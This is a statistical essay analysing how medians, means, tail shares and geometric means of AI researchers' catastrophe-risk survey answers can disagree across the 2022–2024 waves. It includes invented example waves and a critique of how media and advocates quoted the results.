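Nobody appears to have published geometric means for successive waves of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and colleagues summarise the catastrophe answers with medians, means and tail shares. Anyone could calculate a geometric mean from the released data after choosing a floor to replace the zeros, but the effect of the floor depends on the share of zeros, which was 25% in 2022 and could have been as high as 36% in 2023. Each tenfold cut in the floor would divide the geometric mean by 1.8 at 25% and by 2.3 at 36%, so the choice of floor could reverse the apparent trend between the two waves.

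## A worked example in which the summaries disagree

Changing the floor value can turn a fall in the geometric mean into a rise. The other summaries can also contradict one another about the same two waves, and a small example shows why. It uses two invented waves of 100 respondents each, separate from the invented groups in earlier sections.

| Answer | Wave A | Wave B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 15 |
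| 1% | 12 | 27 |
| 5% | 15 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 19 | 8 |
| 40% | 0 | 10 |
| 80% | 9 | 0 |

Wave A has the same median, mean, share of zeros (25%), and shares at 10% or more and 50% or more as AI Impacts published for the long-run impact question in 2022. Wave B matches the published results for 2023, including the 58% who gave at least 5%, but its share of zeros is a guess because the organisers have not published that figure.

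| Summary | Wave A | Wave B | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | same |
| Interpolated median | 6.6% | 4.7% | fell |
| Mean | 13.9% | 8.9% | fell |
| Mean after trimming 10% from each end | 8.1% | 6.1% | fell |
| Share above 0% | 75% | 85% | rose |
| Share at 10% or more | 48% | 38% | fell |
| Share at 40% or more | 9% | 10% | rose |
| Share at 50% or more | 9% | 0% | fell |
| Geometric mean, floor value 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | fell |
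| Geometric mean, floor value 0.01% | 1.7% | 2.0% | rose |

A reporter could cite a correct calculation to say that researchers' concern had not changed, that it had dropped by a third, or that more researchers than before saw some risk of catastrophe.

### Where the curves cross

The summaries disagree because the exceedance curves of the two waves cross. Wave B's curve is higher up to 1%, wave A's is higher from 1% to 20%, wave B's is very slightly higher from 20% to 40%, and wave A's is higher above 40%.

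| Threshold | Wave A | Wave B | A's lead, in points | Lead × width | Lead × doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0%, up to 1% | 75% | 85% | −10 | −0.1 | −10 for each doubling |
| above 1%, up to 5% | 63% | 58% | +5 | +0.2 | +11.6 |
| above 5%, up to 10% | 48% | 38% | +10 | +0.5 | +10 |
| above 10%, up to 20% | 28% | 18% | +10 | +1.0 | +10 |
| above 20%, up to 40% | 9% | 10% | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |
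| above 40%, up to 80% | 9% | 0% | +9 | +3.6 | +9 |

The "lead × width" column adds up to 5.0, the difference between the two means. Wave B's lead at the bottom hardly affects the mean, because that stretch is only one percentage point wide. The stretch from 40% to 80% accounts for 3.6 of the 5 points, and all 3.6 come from nine people.

The geometric mean weights each stretch of thresholds by the number of doublings it contains. Above 1%, wave A's total advantage is 39.6. Below 1%, wave B gains 10 for every doubling between 1% and the floor, the value substituted for answers of 0%. Wave B therefore catches up when the floor is 0.064%, about four halvings below 1%, and both geometric means are then 2.7%. Wave A has the higher geometric mean if the people who wrote 0% typically meant more than about 1 in 1,600, and wave B does if they typically meant less.

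Even the two kinds of geometric mean can disagree. With a floor of 0.05%, the geometric mean of probabilities rises from 2.50% in wave A to 2.56% in wave B, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.0% to 2.8%. The gap between 40% and 80% is wider in odds than in probabilities, so the direction of change in the geometric mean of odds reverses at a lower floor, about 0.02%.

### When the summaries have to agree

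Statisticians have a name for the case in which the curves don't cross. Wave X has first-order stochastic dominance over wave Y if

S_X(t) ≥ S_Y(t) for every threshold t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. In other words, X's exceedance curve S is never below Y's and is somewhere above it.

Suppose that X dominates Y and both have 100 respondents. If we sort the answers in each wave and pair them by rank, every answer in X is at least as high as its partner in Y, so we could turn Y into X purely by raising answers. Any summary that never falls when a respondent raises their answer must therefore be at least as high for X as for Y. This covers the mean, the median, trimmed means, every tail share and the geometric mean with any floor.

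Suppose that 15 of the 27 people who answered 1% in wave B had answered 0%, and one of the ten who answered 40% had answered 20%. Call the result wave C. It fits the published 2023 figures about as well as wave B does, but unlike wave B, it is dominated by wave A. From A to C the mean falls from 13.9% to 8.5%, no tail share rises at any threshold, and the geometric mean falls whatever the floor (from 4.4% to 3.2% at 0.5%, and from 1.7% to 1.0% at 0.01%). The median stays at 5%, because dominance prevents these summaries from rising but doesn't require all of them to fall.

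The interpolated median is an exception, because it can go down when somebody's answer goes up. If 49 people answer 0% and 51 answer 10%, the interpolated median is 5.1%. If one of the 49 switches to 1%, it drops to 1.5%, because the sloping line now passes through a new point at 1%. The example is extreme, and clusters of answers at 1% and 5% make such a drop much less likely in the AI surveys, but it is a reason not to rely on the interpolated median alone.

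When the curves cross, there are always at least two summaries that disagree, namely the tail shares at a threshold on each side of the crossing. Whether the mean goes one way or the other depends on the sizes of the gaps. The mean, the tail share and the logarithm of the geometric mean are all averages of some score u(p) that a respondent earns for answering p, and the change in any such average from A to B is

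∫ u′(t) × [S_B(t) − S_A(t)] dt.

For the mean, u′(t) is 1 everywhere. For the geometric mean it is 1/t, which grows without bound as t approaches zero, and for a tail share it is a spike at the threshold. The choice of score can reverse the result if and only if the bracket changes sign across thresholds.

Noise alone can make some curves cross. With as many respondents as the real 2022 and 2023 waves had, wave B's 10-point lead at the bottom would be about 5 standard errors, but its one-point lead between 20% and 40% would be less than one standard error. Only the 10-point lead would be good evidence that the curves cross in the whole population.

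### Comparing whole distributions

The simplest remedy is to plot both curves on one chart, where a reader can see that wave B has fewer people who dismiss the risk altogether and fewer who think it high. On the usual percentage scale, the first change takes up only a hundredth of the chart's width, so a second chart with a logarithmic scale is useful.

Quantile differences give the same information in numbers by comparing respondents at several places in the order, not just the middle.

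| Percentile | Wave A | Wave B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 0% | 1% | +1 |
| 40th | 5% | 1% | −4 |
| 50th (the median) | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 60th | 10% | 5% | −5 |
| 70th | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 80th | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| 95th | 80% | 40% | −40 |

The median falls where the two waves have the same answer. When each wave's 100 answers are sorted and compared rank by rank, wave B's answer is lower at 34 ranks, higher at 11 and the same at 55. The ranks don't track individual people. Heaping also affects quantile differences, which are zero at the 50th and 70th percentiles, so a few percentiles picked at random could mislead almost as badly as the median.

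The Mann-Whitney probability is the chance that a randomly chosen respondent from wave A gave a higher answer than one from wave B, counting a tie as half. Wave A's respondent gave the higher answer in 45.1% of pairs and wave B's in 39.4%, and the two tied in the remaining 15.5%. Wave A's probability is therefore 52.8%, where 50% would mean that neither wave tends to be higher. The calculation needs no threshold, and it needs no floor value because a zero is the lowest answer whatever it stands for.

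The Mann-Whitney probability is limited because it uses only the order of the answers. If the nine people at 80% had answered 41%, it would be the same, although the mean would be 3.5 points lower. With the real numbers of respondents, 52.8% would be only about 2 standard errors from even, compared with more than 4 for the fall in the share at 10% or more. If one wave dominates the other, its probability is at least 50%, but the curves can cross even when the figure is above 50%. Here the probability indicates a slight fall in concern but doesn't show the increase at the bottom, so it is best published next to the curves.

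### Inflation expectations

Economists who study inflation have often seen the spread of opinion change before the middle does. *Losing the Inflation Anchor* (Reis, 2021) used a University of Michigan survey that asked American households in the late 1960s and early 1970s how much they expected prices to rise. The average answer showed no clear trend, although actual inflation was climbing. From about 1968, however, the answers spread out as fewer households expected low inflation. Reis combined the spread with gold prices and professional forecasts, and estimated that underlying expectations had risen by 2.3 percentage points between 1967 and 1970.

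The pattern returned in 2021 and developed much faster. Andrew Glover, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, compared household answers from February 2019 and February 2021. The 2021 median was 3.3%, only slightly above its usual pre-pandemic level, but the spikes near 10% and 15% were larger than in 2019. By May 2022 the median was 5.3%.

Reis's *The Burst of High Inflation in 2021–22* describes the same sequence in both episodes and in the early 1980s, when inflation fell. The skewness (how lopsided the answers are) changed first, then the standard deviation, then the median. The upper tail does not always move first, however. The chapter reports that skewness rose at the end of the 1960s, whereas the 2021 paper measured a fall, because the low answers were disappearing. In Brazil after 2011, a group of households instead separated from the rest by giving higher answers. It is safer to conclude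 that the median tends to move late and that the first change can come at either end.

An early change in the tail doesn't always spread to everybody else. In a published reply, the economist Gorodnichenko (2021) calls a growing right tail a useful warning of future inflation but lists false alarms in the early 1990s, before the 2008 recession and in 2011–12, when households reacted to things like the price of gasoline but high inflation did not follow. His objection applies to using the tail as a forecast. The households' opinions had still changed, which matters to someone studying opinion.

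The share of AI researchers who gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad outcome tripled between 2016 and 2022 while the median did not change, which looks like the first stage of Reis's sequence. In 2023 the median had still not moved, and the mean had fallen. There is also no strong reason to expect AI researchers to follow the sequence. Households see prices rise every week, so people who ignored the news eventually catch up, but there is no such regular measure of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

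In *Why did inflation rise and fall in 2021-24?*, Reis (2026) found that disagreement among American households stayed high after their average inflation expectation came down. He advises researchers to capture the whole distribution of beliefs unless they commit to one theory of how those beliefs affect prices. This advice also suits the AI surveys, since the right summary of their answers depends on how someone intends to use it.

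### A Harvard audience, before and after

Most surveys of opinion on AI catastrophe question different people each time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small study that questioned the same people before and after an event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

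The audience answered the same questions before and after. The main question used the wording of the general extinction question, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges instead of a blank: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
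| Median | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |

Here the median moved much more than the other summaries. Kestin and Soares report that it rose from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the two ranges. But they would have recorded the same change whether the median respondent's belief had gone from 59% to 61% or from 41% to 79%, because the median can move only in jumps of 20 points in the middle of this scale. The mean's 6.4-point rise is a better measure of the change, although it too assumes that each person's belief is at the midpoint of their range.

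The ranges would also change a comparison of waves A and B. Answers of 0% and 1% would both count as "under 5%", so the crossing at the low end would disappear, and so would the reversal it causes in the geometric mean. The means would be uncertain too, because neighboring ranges share endpoints, and these are round numbers that people like to give. Someone whose estimate is 20% could tick either "5–20%" or "20–40%". Depending on such choices, wave A's mean would be anywhere between 14% and 19%, and wave B's between 10% and 13%.

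The Harvard study's great advantage is that it can follow individuals. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Comparing exceedance curves cannot produce those numbers. Even if the same 100 people had answered in waves A and B, the totals would be consistent with anywhere from 30 to 100 of them changing their answers.

Following individuals also shows who moved. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 60% went up and nobody went down. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% went up and 3% went down. Two of the ten self-described experts went down and none went up, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion.

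The study is weak evidence about opinion in general. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and its median before the talk was already about ten times that of AI researchers. People who have just heard a speaker argue that a danger is real may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study.

The same method would be far more informative with AI researchers. In 2022 AI Impacts set out to try it by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues for a separate "matched panel". Such a panel can separate changes in researchers' opinions from changes in who answers the survey, which the published comparison of 2022 with 2023 cannot do.

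## Why the questions about extinction itself show no fall

On the long-run impact question, the mean and the share of respondents at 10% or more both fell between 2022 and 2023. The extinction questions, which came later in the same survey, show no such fall. The table gives Grace and colleagues' published results for these questions. The interquartile range is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentile answers.

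| Variant and wave | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 | 25% to 50% |
| General, 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% | 19 | 47% |
| Loss of control, 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 | 50% or more |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% | 29 | 51% |
| Hundred-year, 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 | 41% |

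The organisers' papers give the last column only for 2023, so the 2022 entries are limits derived from the medians and interquartile ranges. The exact shares wouldn't help much, because the 2022 groups were so small. On the general question, the 95% interval for the change in the share would extend about 8 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a ten-point fall like the one on the long-run impact question would be only just detectable.

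Neither the medians nor the interquartile ranges changed, but this is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems. Quartiles, like medians, tend to stay on round numbers, and these were probably 1% and 20% on the general question and 1% and 30% on the loss-of-control question. The means are better evidence of whether opinion changed.

### How large a fall the means rule out

On the general question, the mean rose by 0.5 points with a standard error of √(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321), or 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 4.3. The loss-of-control mean fell by 1.1 points with a standard error of 2.3, so its interval runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 3.4. Taken alone, the loss-of-control answers are consistent with a fall as large as the five points on the long-run impact question, but the general answers are not.

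The average of the two changes, weighted by precision, is a fall of 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 2.7. A five-point fall is more than 3 standard errors from this average.

A fall of about a third, like that in the long-run impact mean, is even less likely. It would have cut the general extinction mean from 15.7% to about 10% and the loss-of-control mean from 20.5% to about 13%. But a fall of two or three points, or a rise of two, is quite possible.

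### A gap that opened in a year

In 2022 the two kinds of question gave similar means, 14% for the long-run impact question and 15.7% for the general extinction question. In 2023 the means were 9% and 16.2%, so the gap had grown from about 2 points to about 7. (All four medians were 5%.)

The widening is probably not just chance. The long-run impact mean fell by 4.8 points more than the extinction means did, a difference of 2.2 to 2.7 standard errors. The standard error is at most 2.2 points, and about 1.8 if answers to the long-run impact question were as spread out as answers to the general extinction question. It is probably a little smaller than these estimates, since many of the same people answered both questions.

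The 2023 gap runs in the wrong direction. "Extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or permanent disempowerment, so it should get the higher number. The long-run impact question, unlike the extinction questions, also assumes that HLMI will exist.

Suppose one researcher gave the two 2023 means as their answers and was 90% sure that HLMI would exist. The futures with HLMI would account for at most 8.1 points (0.9 × 9%) of the 16.2%. The other 8.1 points would have to come from the 10% of futures without HLMI, so AI would have to destroy or disempower humanity in at least 81% of those. Hardly anyone can think that AI is nine times as dangerous if it never reaches human level, though a few people may worry about weaker AI helping someone build a terrible weapon.

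So most of the 2023 gap must come from how the survey asks the questions. But the wording of both kinds of question was the same in 2022 as in 2023, and the gap in 2022 was small.

### Small groups in 2022

Perhaps the 311 people who answered an extinction question in 2022 happened to be less worried than the rest. Their answers would then understate that year's level of concern and hide a real fall since.

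The general mean for 2022 has a standard error of 1.8 points. A five-point fall to 16% would require a true 2022 figure of 21%, which would make the sample mean about 3 standard errors too low. Chance would also have had to skew the loss-of-control group somewhat. It could easily account for a point or two of the gap, though.

The released answers can be used to check this. Nearly everyone who answered an extinction question in 2022 had presumably also answered the long-run impact question. If the 311 were, by chance, an unusually unworried group, their mean on the long-run impact question should be well below the 14% for all 559. If it is about 14%, chance differences of this kind are not the explanation.

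### A different sample in 2023

The new venues, the $50 payments and the higher completion rate of 2023 might all have brought in people who were less worried.

In 2023 the same people answered both kinds of question. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, 97% of respondents answered the long-run impact question and 95% answered an extinction question. The mean was 9% for the first and about 16.6% across all three variants of the second, though the two kinds of question cover nearly the same outcome. If the sample had been less worried, both means should have fallen.

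The published comparison of venues also gives little reason to think the new venues caused the fall in the long-run impact mean. Grace and colleagues split the people who opened the 2023 survey into 1,895 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 who hadn't. For 35 of 38 milestones, the dates by which the two groups gave AI a 50% chance of success differed by less than seven months. The largest difference was 6.3 years, for full automation of labor, which respondents put nearly a century away. Anyone could repeat the comparison with the catastrophe answers. If the new venues did cause the fall, the 2023 mean among NeurIPS and ICML authors alone should still be about 14%.

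If the new venues brought in more researchers educated in Asia, the answers on extinction would have risen relative to the answers on long-run impact. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those from Europe and North America. On the long-run impact question, the medians for Asia and North America were both 5%.

A change in the share of respondents who studied in Asia probably had too small an effect to explain why the extinction answers show no fall. About 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region appears in the HLMI forecasts had studied in Asia. Even if that share had doubled since 2022 and those researchers' extinction answers averaged 10 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the mean would have risen by only about 2 points.

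Respondents dropping out explains the fall in the long-run impact mean better than it explains why the extinction means did not fall too. The extinction questions come at the end, so if the 2022 survey lost its least worried respondents along the way, that year's extinction means should have been inflated at least as much as the long-run impact mean, and should have fallen at least as much in 2023.

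Answers to questions about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell give some support to the idea that the 2023 sample had fewer people with strong views. Russell argues that a highly advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, 21% of respondents rated this among the most important problems in the field and 37% rated it very important. In 2023 the figures were 13% and 41%. The share who thought it much harder than other problems fell from 26% to 21%, and the share who thought it harder rose from 31% to 36%. On both questions, people seem to have moved from the strongest answer to the next one down.

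A drop in strong views should also have narrowed the spread of the extinction answers, but the spread barely changed. The standard deviation went from 22.1 to 23.0 on the general question and from 26.2 to 26.0 on the loss-of-control question.

### Five boxes or one blank

Points for "extremely bad" compete with points for four other outcomes, whereas nothing competes with the single number on an extinction question.

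Small differences in wording clearly affect answers in this survey. AI Impacts suggested that the higher median on the loss-of-control question in 2022 might come from noise or from the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more probable than the broad category it belongs to. Noise now looks like the weaker explanation, because the loss-of-control mean was higher than the broader question's by 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.2 points in 2023, and the two differences together are about 3 standard errors from zero. By contrast, adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%, although it ruled out everything after about 2123.

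The difference in format existed in both years, so it explains why there is a gap but not why the gap grew. For the gap to grow, something must have changed in how people filled in the boxes.

One possible explanation is that respondents could not skip the long-run impact question in 2023. It was the only question answered by everyone who saw it, probably because the survey software did not let them continue otherwise. Respondents with no opinion still had to assign 100 points among the outcomes, and might well have put them all on the middle ones.

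If people could skip the question in 2022, that would explain less than a third of the fall. The organisers report that more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. Since 559 people answered this one, at most 62 skipped it. If all 62 had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 12.6% instead of 14%.

Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Grace says in the FAQ that half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday dangers from AI, such as misinformation and worsening inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. These questions were new, and 1,345 people answered them. Someone who has just thought about misinformation might give more points to "on balance bad" and fewer to "extremely bad".

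This is easy to test, because the software chose at random which half rated the everyday dangers. But the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole fall. If the other half had averaged 14%, as in 2022, the half who rated the everyday dangers would have had to average 4% to bring the overall mean down to 9%.

The format could also have interacted with the change in the sample. If the 2023 survey reached more people with no settled view, they might have left the last of five boxes at zero but written 10 or 50 in a blank. That would lower the long-run impact mean and hold up the extinction means, even if the new respondents were no less worried than the old ones.

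If so, the share of zeros on the long-run impact question should be higher in 2023 than the 25% of 2022, and the gap between the two kinds of question should be widest among people who have thought little about the subject. The published medians are evidence against the second prediction, because they differ only among people who had thought a lot about the subject (5% on the long-run impact question and 9% on the extinction questions). Medians are a crude measure for this, and the means for the same groups would be a fairer test.

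### A change of opinion

Researchers may also have changed their minds. If they had simply become less worried about AI, the extinction means should have fallen along with the other mean, so any real change must have been more complicated.

Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, compared with 2060 for those in 2022. Perhaps they had become surer that it would arrive but more hopeful about what it would do. The first change would raise answers to the extinction questions, which don't assume HLMI, and the second would lower answers both to those questions and to the ones that do assume it. But even someone certain of HLMI who gave 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes could not consistently give 16% to extinction.

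Publicity is a more plausible explanation. Two widely signed open letters on AI safety appeared between the waves, and one of them was a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. Seeing so many colleagues sign it may have made 10% seem a respectable answer to a question about extinction, without changing what researchers thought about the five outcomes. In that case, the extinction answers would have risen if the sample had stayed the same, but a less worried sample offset the rise. The two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly on both variants, which would be quite a coincidence, but the intervals are wide enough to allow it.

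Only answers from the same people in both years could distinguish the publicity explanation from the others. Some of the 2022 respondents presumably took the 2023 survey too, and the organisers may be able to match their answers, though nobody else can because the answers are anonymised. If publicity is the explanation, people who took both surveys should have raised their extinction answers and left their other answers roughly unchanged.

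On present evidence, the question format explains most of the 2023 gap. The 2022 gap was probably so small because of some mixture of chance in the small groups and changes in the sample and the order of questions, none of which is large enough to explain it alone.

### The 2024 wave

In October 2025 Grace described the results of the 2024 wave as "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them, with answers from 1,580 researchers, under a title that describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A reader can't tell from that wording whether any summary of the catastrophe answers rose or fell.

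The 2024 wave gives a better comparison with 2023 than the 2022 wave does. The survey had already expanded from two venues to six in 2023, so a difference between 2023 and 2024 is less likely to come from a change in the kind of researcher surveyed. The groups are also larger. If the software assigned the questions in the same proportions as in 2023, about 750 people received the general extinction question in 2024, and the 95% interval for the change in its mean since 2023 would be about 2 points either side, half the width of the interval for 2022 to 2023.

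The useful comparison is between the long-run impact mean and the general extinction mean. If the 2022 gap was unusual, because of chance or the way that survey ran, the 2024 gap should again be about 7 points. If it went back to about 2 points, the 2023 gap was the unusual one. If both means moved together by several points from 2023 to 2024, a change in opinion would be a much more natural explanation than it is for the change between 2022 and 2023.

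The results may also depend on who replies. In 2024 the organisers added a link through which people who didn't want to take the survey could say why. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands of invitations, and 2 of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. That is too few to estimate anything, and a busy researcher who ignored the survey probably ignored the link too. Conversely, people might respond because they know the organisers' work on AI risk. Four of the 2024 respondents mentioned Grace by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found no systematic difference in response rates, though she notes that this was not a careful experiment.

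### Other signs of concern

The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues came between the first two waves and had the lowest median of the series, 2% for an extremely bad outcome. They invited 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018, and 524 took part. The medians for the other four outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16% and 10%.

The drop in the median from 5% to 2% may not mean that concern dipped much before 2022. Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of HLMI, among other things, and if few people answer 3% or 4%, a small shift in opinion is enough to move the median that far. The median for "extremely good" was 20% in 2016 and 2019, and 10% in 2022 and 2023. So the clearest difference between the earlier and later surveys is that the typical respondent became less hopeful about the best outcome.

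Support for safety research has grown more plainly. The survey asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The share who said "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. (AI Impacts' own page gives 69% for 2022, probably because of rounding.)

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
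| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

The increase from 2016 to 2022 is nearly 4 standard errors, even though only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022. All of the increase is in the top category, which more than doubled, much as the share giving catastrophe at least a 50% chance tripled over the same years. From 2022 to 2023 the share changed by only 2 points, which is well within chance. This measure, too, shows no sign of the fall in concern that appears on the long-run impact question.

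The question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research is only a loose measure of concern about catastrophe. The survey's definition of safety research includes work on making models easier to interpret and on formal verification, which someone might want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw an extra example about bias in AI systems, though it made no detectable difference to their answers. And because the question asks about priority relative to the present, the 70% who wanted more in 2023 could reflect greater concern than the 68% in 2022 if society was already giving the subject more attention by 2023.

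Surveys that asked other questions are even harder to compare. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who publish in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. That 36% is a kind of tail share in which each respondent picks the threshold, since one person may call a 1% chance plausible while another requires 20%. Only 327 people answered, about 5% of the target population.

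In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 wave, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Some of the difference between the 35% and the newer majority may come from the answer choices, because the 2023 question asked which of five speeds would make people most optimistic and did not mention stopping.

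## How the same survey is quoted with different summaries

The 2023 survey had four questions about catastrophe, and the answers to each can be summarized by the median, the mean or the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. The medians are 5% or 10%, the means range from 9% to 19.4%, and the shares range from 38% to 51%. All twelve figures are correct, but papers, campaigners and news outlets usually quote only one or two.

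When the results came out, AI Impacts announced that median respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, and that "a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more". The announcement left out the means. "A third" is a little low, since the smallest of the four shares was 38%.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports only a tail share, stating that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance. The survey's figure is for a chance of 10% or more, and the difference matters because so many respondents answered exactly 10%.

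PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI systems, keeps a list of survey results. For 2022 it gives a mean of 14% and a median of 5%, but for 2023 it gives only an average "between 14 and 19.4%". The 14% is the 2022 mean on the long-run impact question, while the 2023 range covers the three extinction questions. PauseAI omits the 2023 long-run impact mean, which was 9%. Readers would naturally conclude from the list that the average had stayed the same or risen, although the long-run impact mean fell by five points and the extinction means hardly changed.

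PauseAI's list also shows a rise from 82% to 86% in the share who think the control problem is important. The figures appear to come from the question about Stuart Russell's argument, where respondents chose from a scale of importance. Only 58% chose one of the two strongest answers in 2022, and 54% in 2023, so PauseAI must also be counting people who chose a milder one. The share therefore rose by four points if milder answers are counted and fell by four if they are not.

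### Shares of people and chances of catastrophe

In a sentence like "38% gave at least a 10% chance", the first percentage is a share of respondents and the second is a probability. Many mistakes come from mixing them up or dropping one.

Grace warned that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe. AI Impacts noted that this misreading makes the result sound much less alarming than it is. If only one researcher in twenty were worried, the other nineteen might all have answered 0%, but in 2022 three quarters of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability above zero.

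Field makes a similar slip with dates, writing that "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026" when asked when AI would exceed human performance. In the survey's aggregate forecasts, the 10% is a probability. It marks the year by which the combined forecast gives the machines a one-in-ten chance of existing, and it does not mean that a tenth of the experts named that year. (The dates also look like those of the 2016 wave, which forecast a 50% chance within 45 years. The 2023 forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.)

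Breezy Scroll, a news site, reported that almost 58% of scholars believe there is a 5% risk of extinction or another very bad outcome. The 58% is the share who answered 5% *or more* on the long-run impact question. Since 38% answered 10% or more, at most about a fifth of respondents could have answered exactly 5%. Omitting "or more" makes a wide range of answers look like majority agreement on one number.

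IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction" for both the general extinction question and the hundred-year one. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high.

Gizmodo's headline gave the median as the researchers' estimate of the chance of extinction. The article also reported that roughly half of the optimists saw a "non-zero" possibility of a bad outcome. That figure was the 48% who gave a bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the share with a non-zero estimate is at least 48% and probably higher. A caption under a chart of the extinction answers used "some researchers" for the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through loss of control.

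### The claim in "The A.I. Dilemma"

Probably the best-known quotation of the survey is of a result from the 2022 wave. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology, quoted it in their talk "The A.I. Dilemma" on March 9, 2023. The talk has had 3.6 million views, according to the Center's *The AI Dilemma*. Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction through loss of control over AI at 10% or more. They compared this to boarding a plane when half of the engineers who make it say there is a 10% chance that everybody goes down.

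Two weeks later, Harris and Raskin repeated the claim in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay written with the historian Yuval Harari (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The three wrote that a survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them put the chance of extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems at 10% or more.

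The "half" comes from the 2022 loss-of-control question, the only catastrophe question that year with a median of 10%. Of the 738 respondents, 162 answered it. A median of 10% means that at least half of them gave 10% or more, so the talk had the right number and cause. However, it left out disempowerment and presented half of those 162 respondents as half of all AI researchers.

The essay restored the mention of disempowerment but attributed the figure to all 700 respondents and applied it to future AI in general. The survey asked 149 people about future AI in general, and their median was 5%, so fewer than half of them could have answered 10% or more. The respondents were also simply people who had published papers at two conferences, and some were students.

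The most defensible version of the claim is in an NBC interview with the two men, transcribed online under the title *Video Link*, where the figure is "nearly half". On the long-run impact question, 48% of 559 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

### Mitchell's objection and the reply

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media panics over technology, called the claim false in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She traced it to the 149 and 162 answers and quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had noted that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Weiss-Blatt thought it quite a stretch to generalize from 81 people to half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members.

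The figure of 81 appears to be half of 162 rather than a count of the answers. If exactly 81 people had answered 10% or more, the two middle answers would probably have been 5% and 10%, and the median would have been 7.5%. The actual count is probably a little higher.

The objection is right about the wording but less convincing about the sample size. The question went to a random group of respondents, and with 162 answers, a share of 50% has a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%. The size of the whole field makes almost no difference to this interval, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. AI Impacts asked the question again in October 2023, and 51% of 661 people gave a probability of 10% or more.

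Non-response is a bigger problem. About five in six of the researchers invited in 2022 never replied, and more answers from the same kind of volunteer would not fix that. "Half of the researchers who responded" is more accurate than "half of researchers".

The survey team replied to this kind of criticism in the October 2025 AI Impacts FAQ, without naming Mitchell. It pointed out that nearly everyone answered one of the extinction questions in 2023, but the talk quoted the 2022 wave, in which only 311 of 738 respondents (42%) did. A better defence for 2022 is that 559 people answered the long-run impact question, with nearly the same result.

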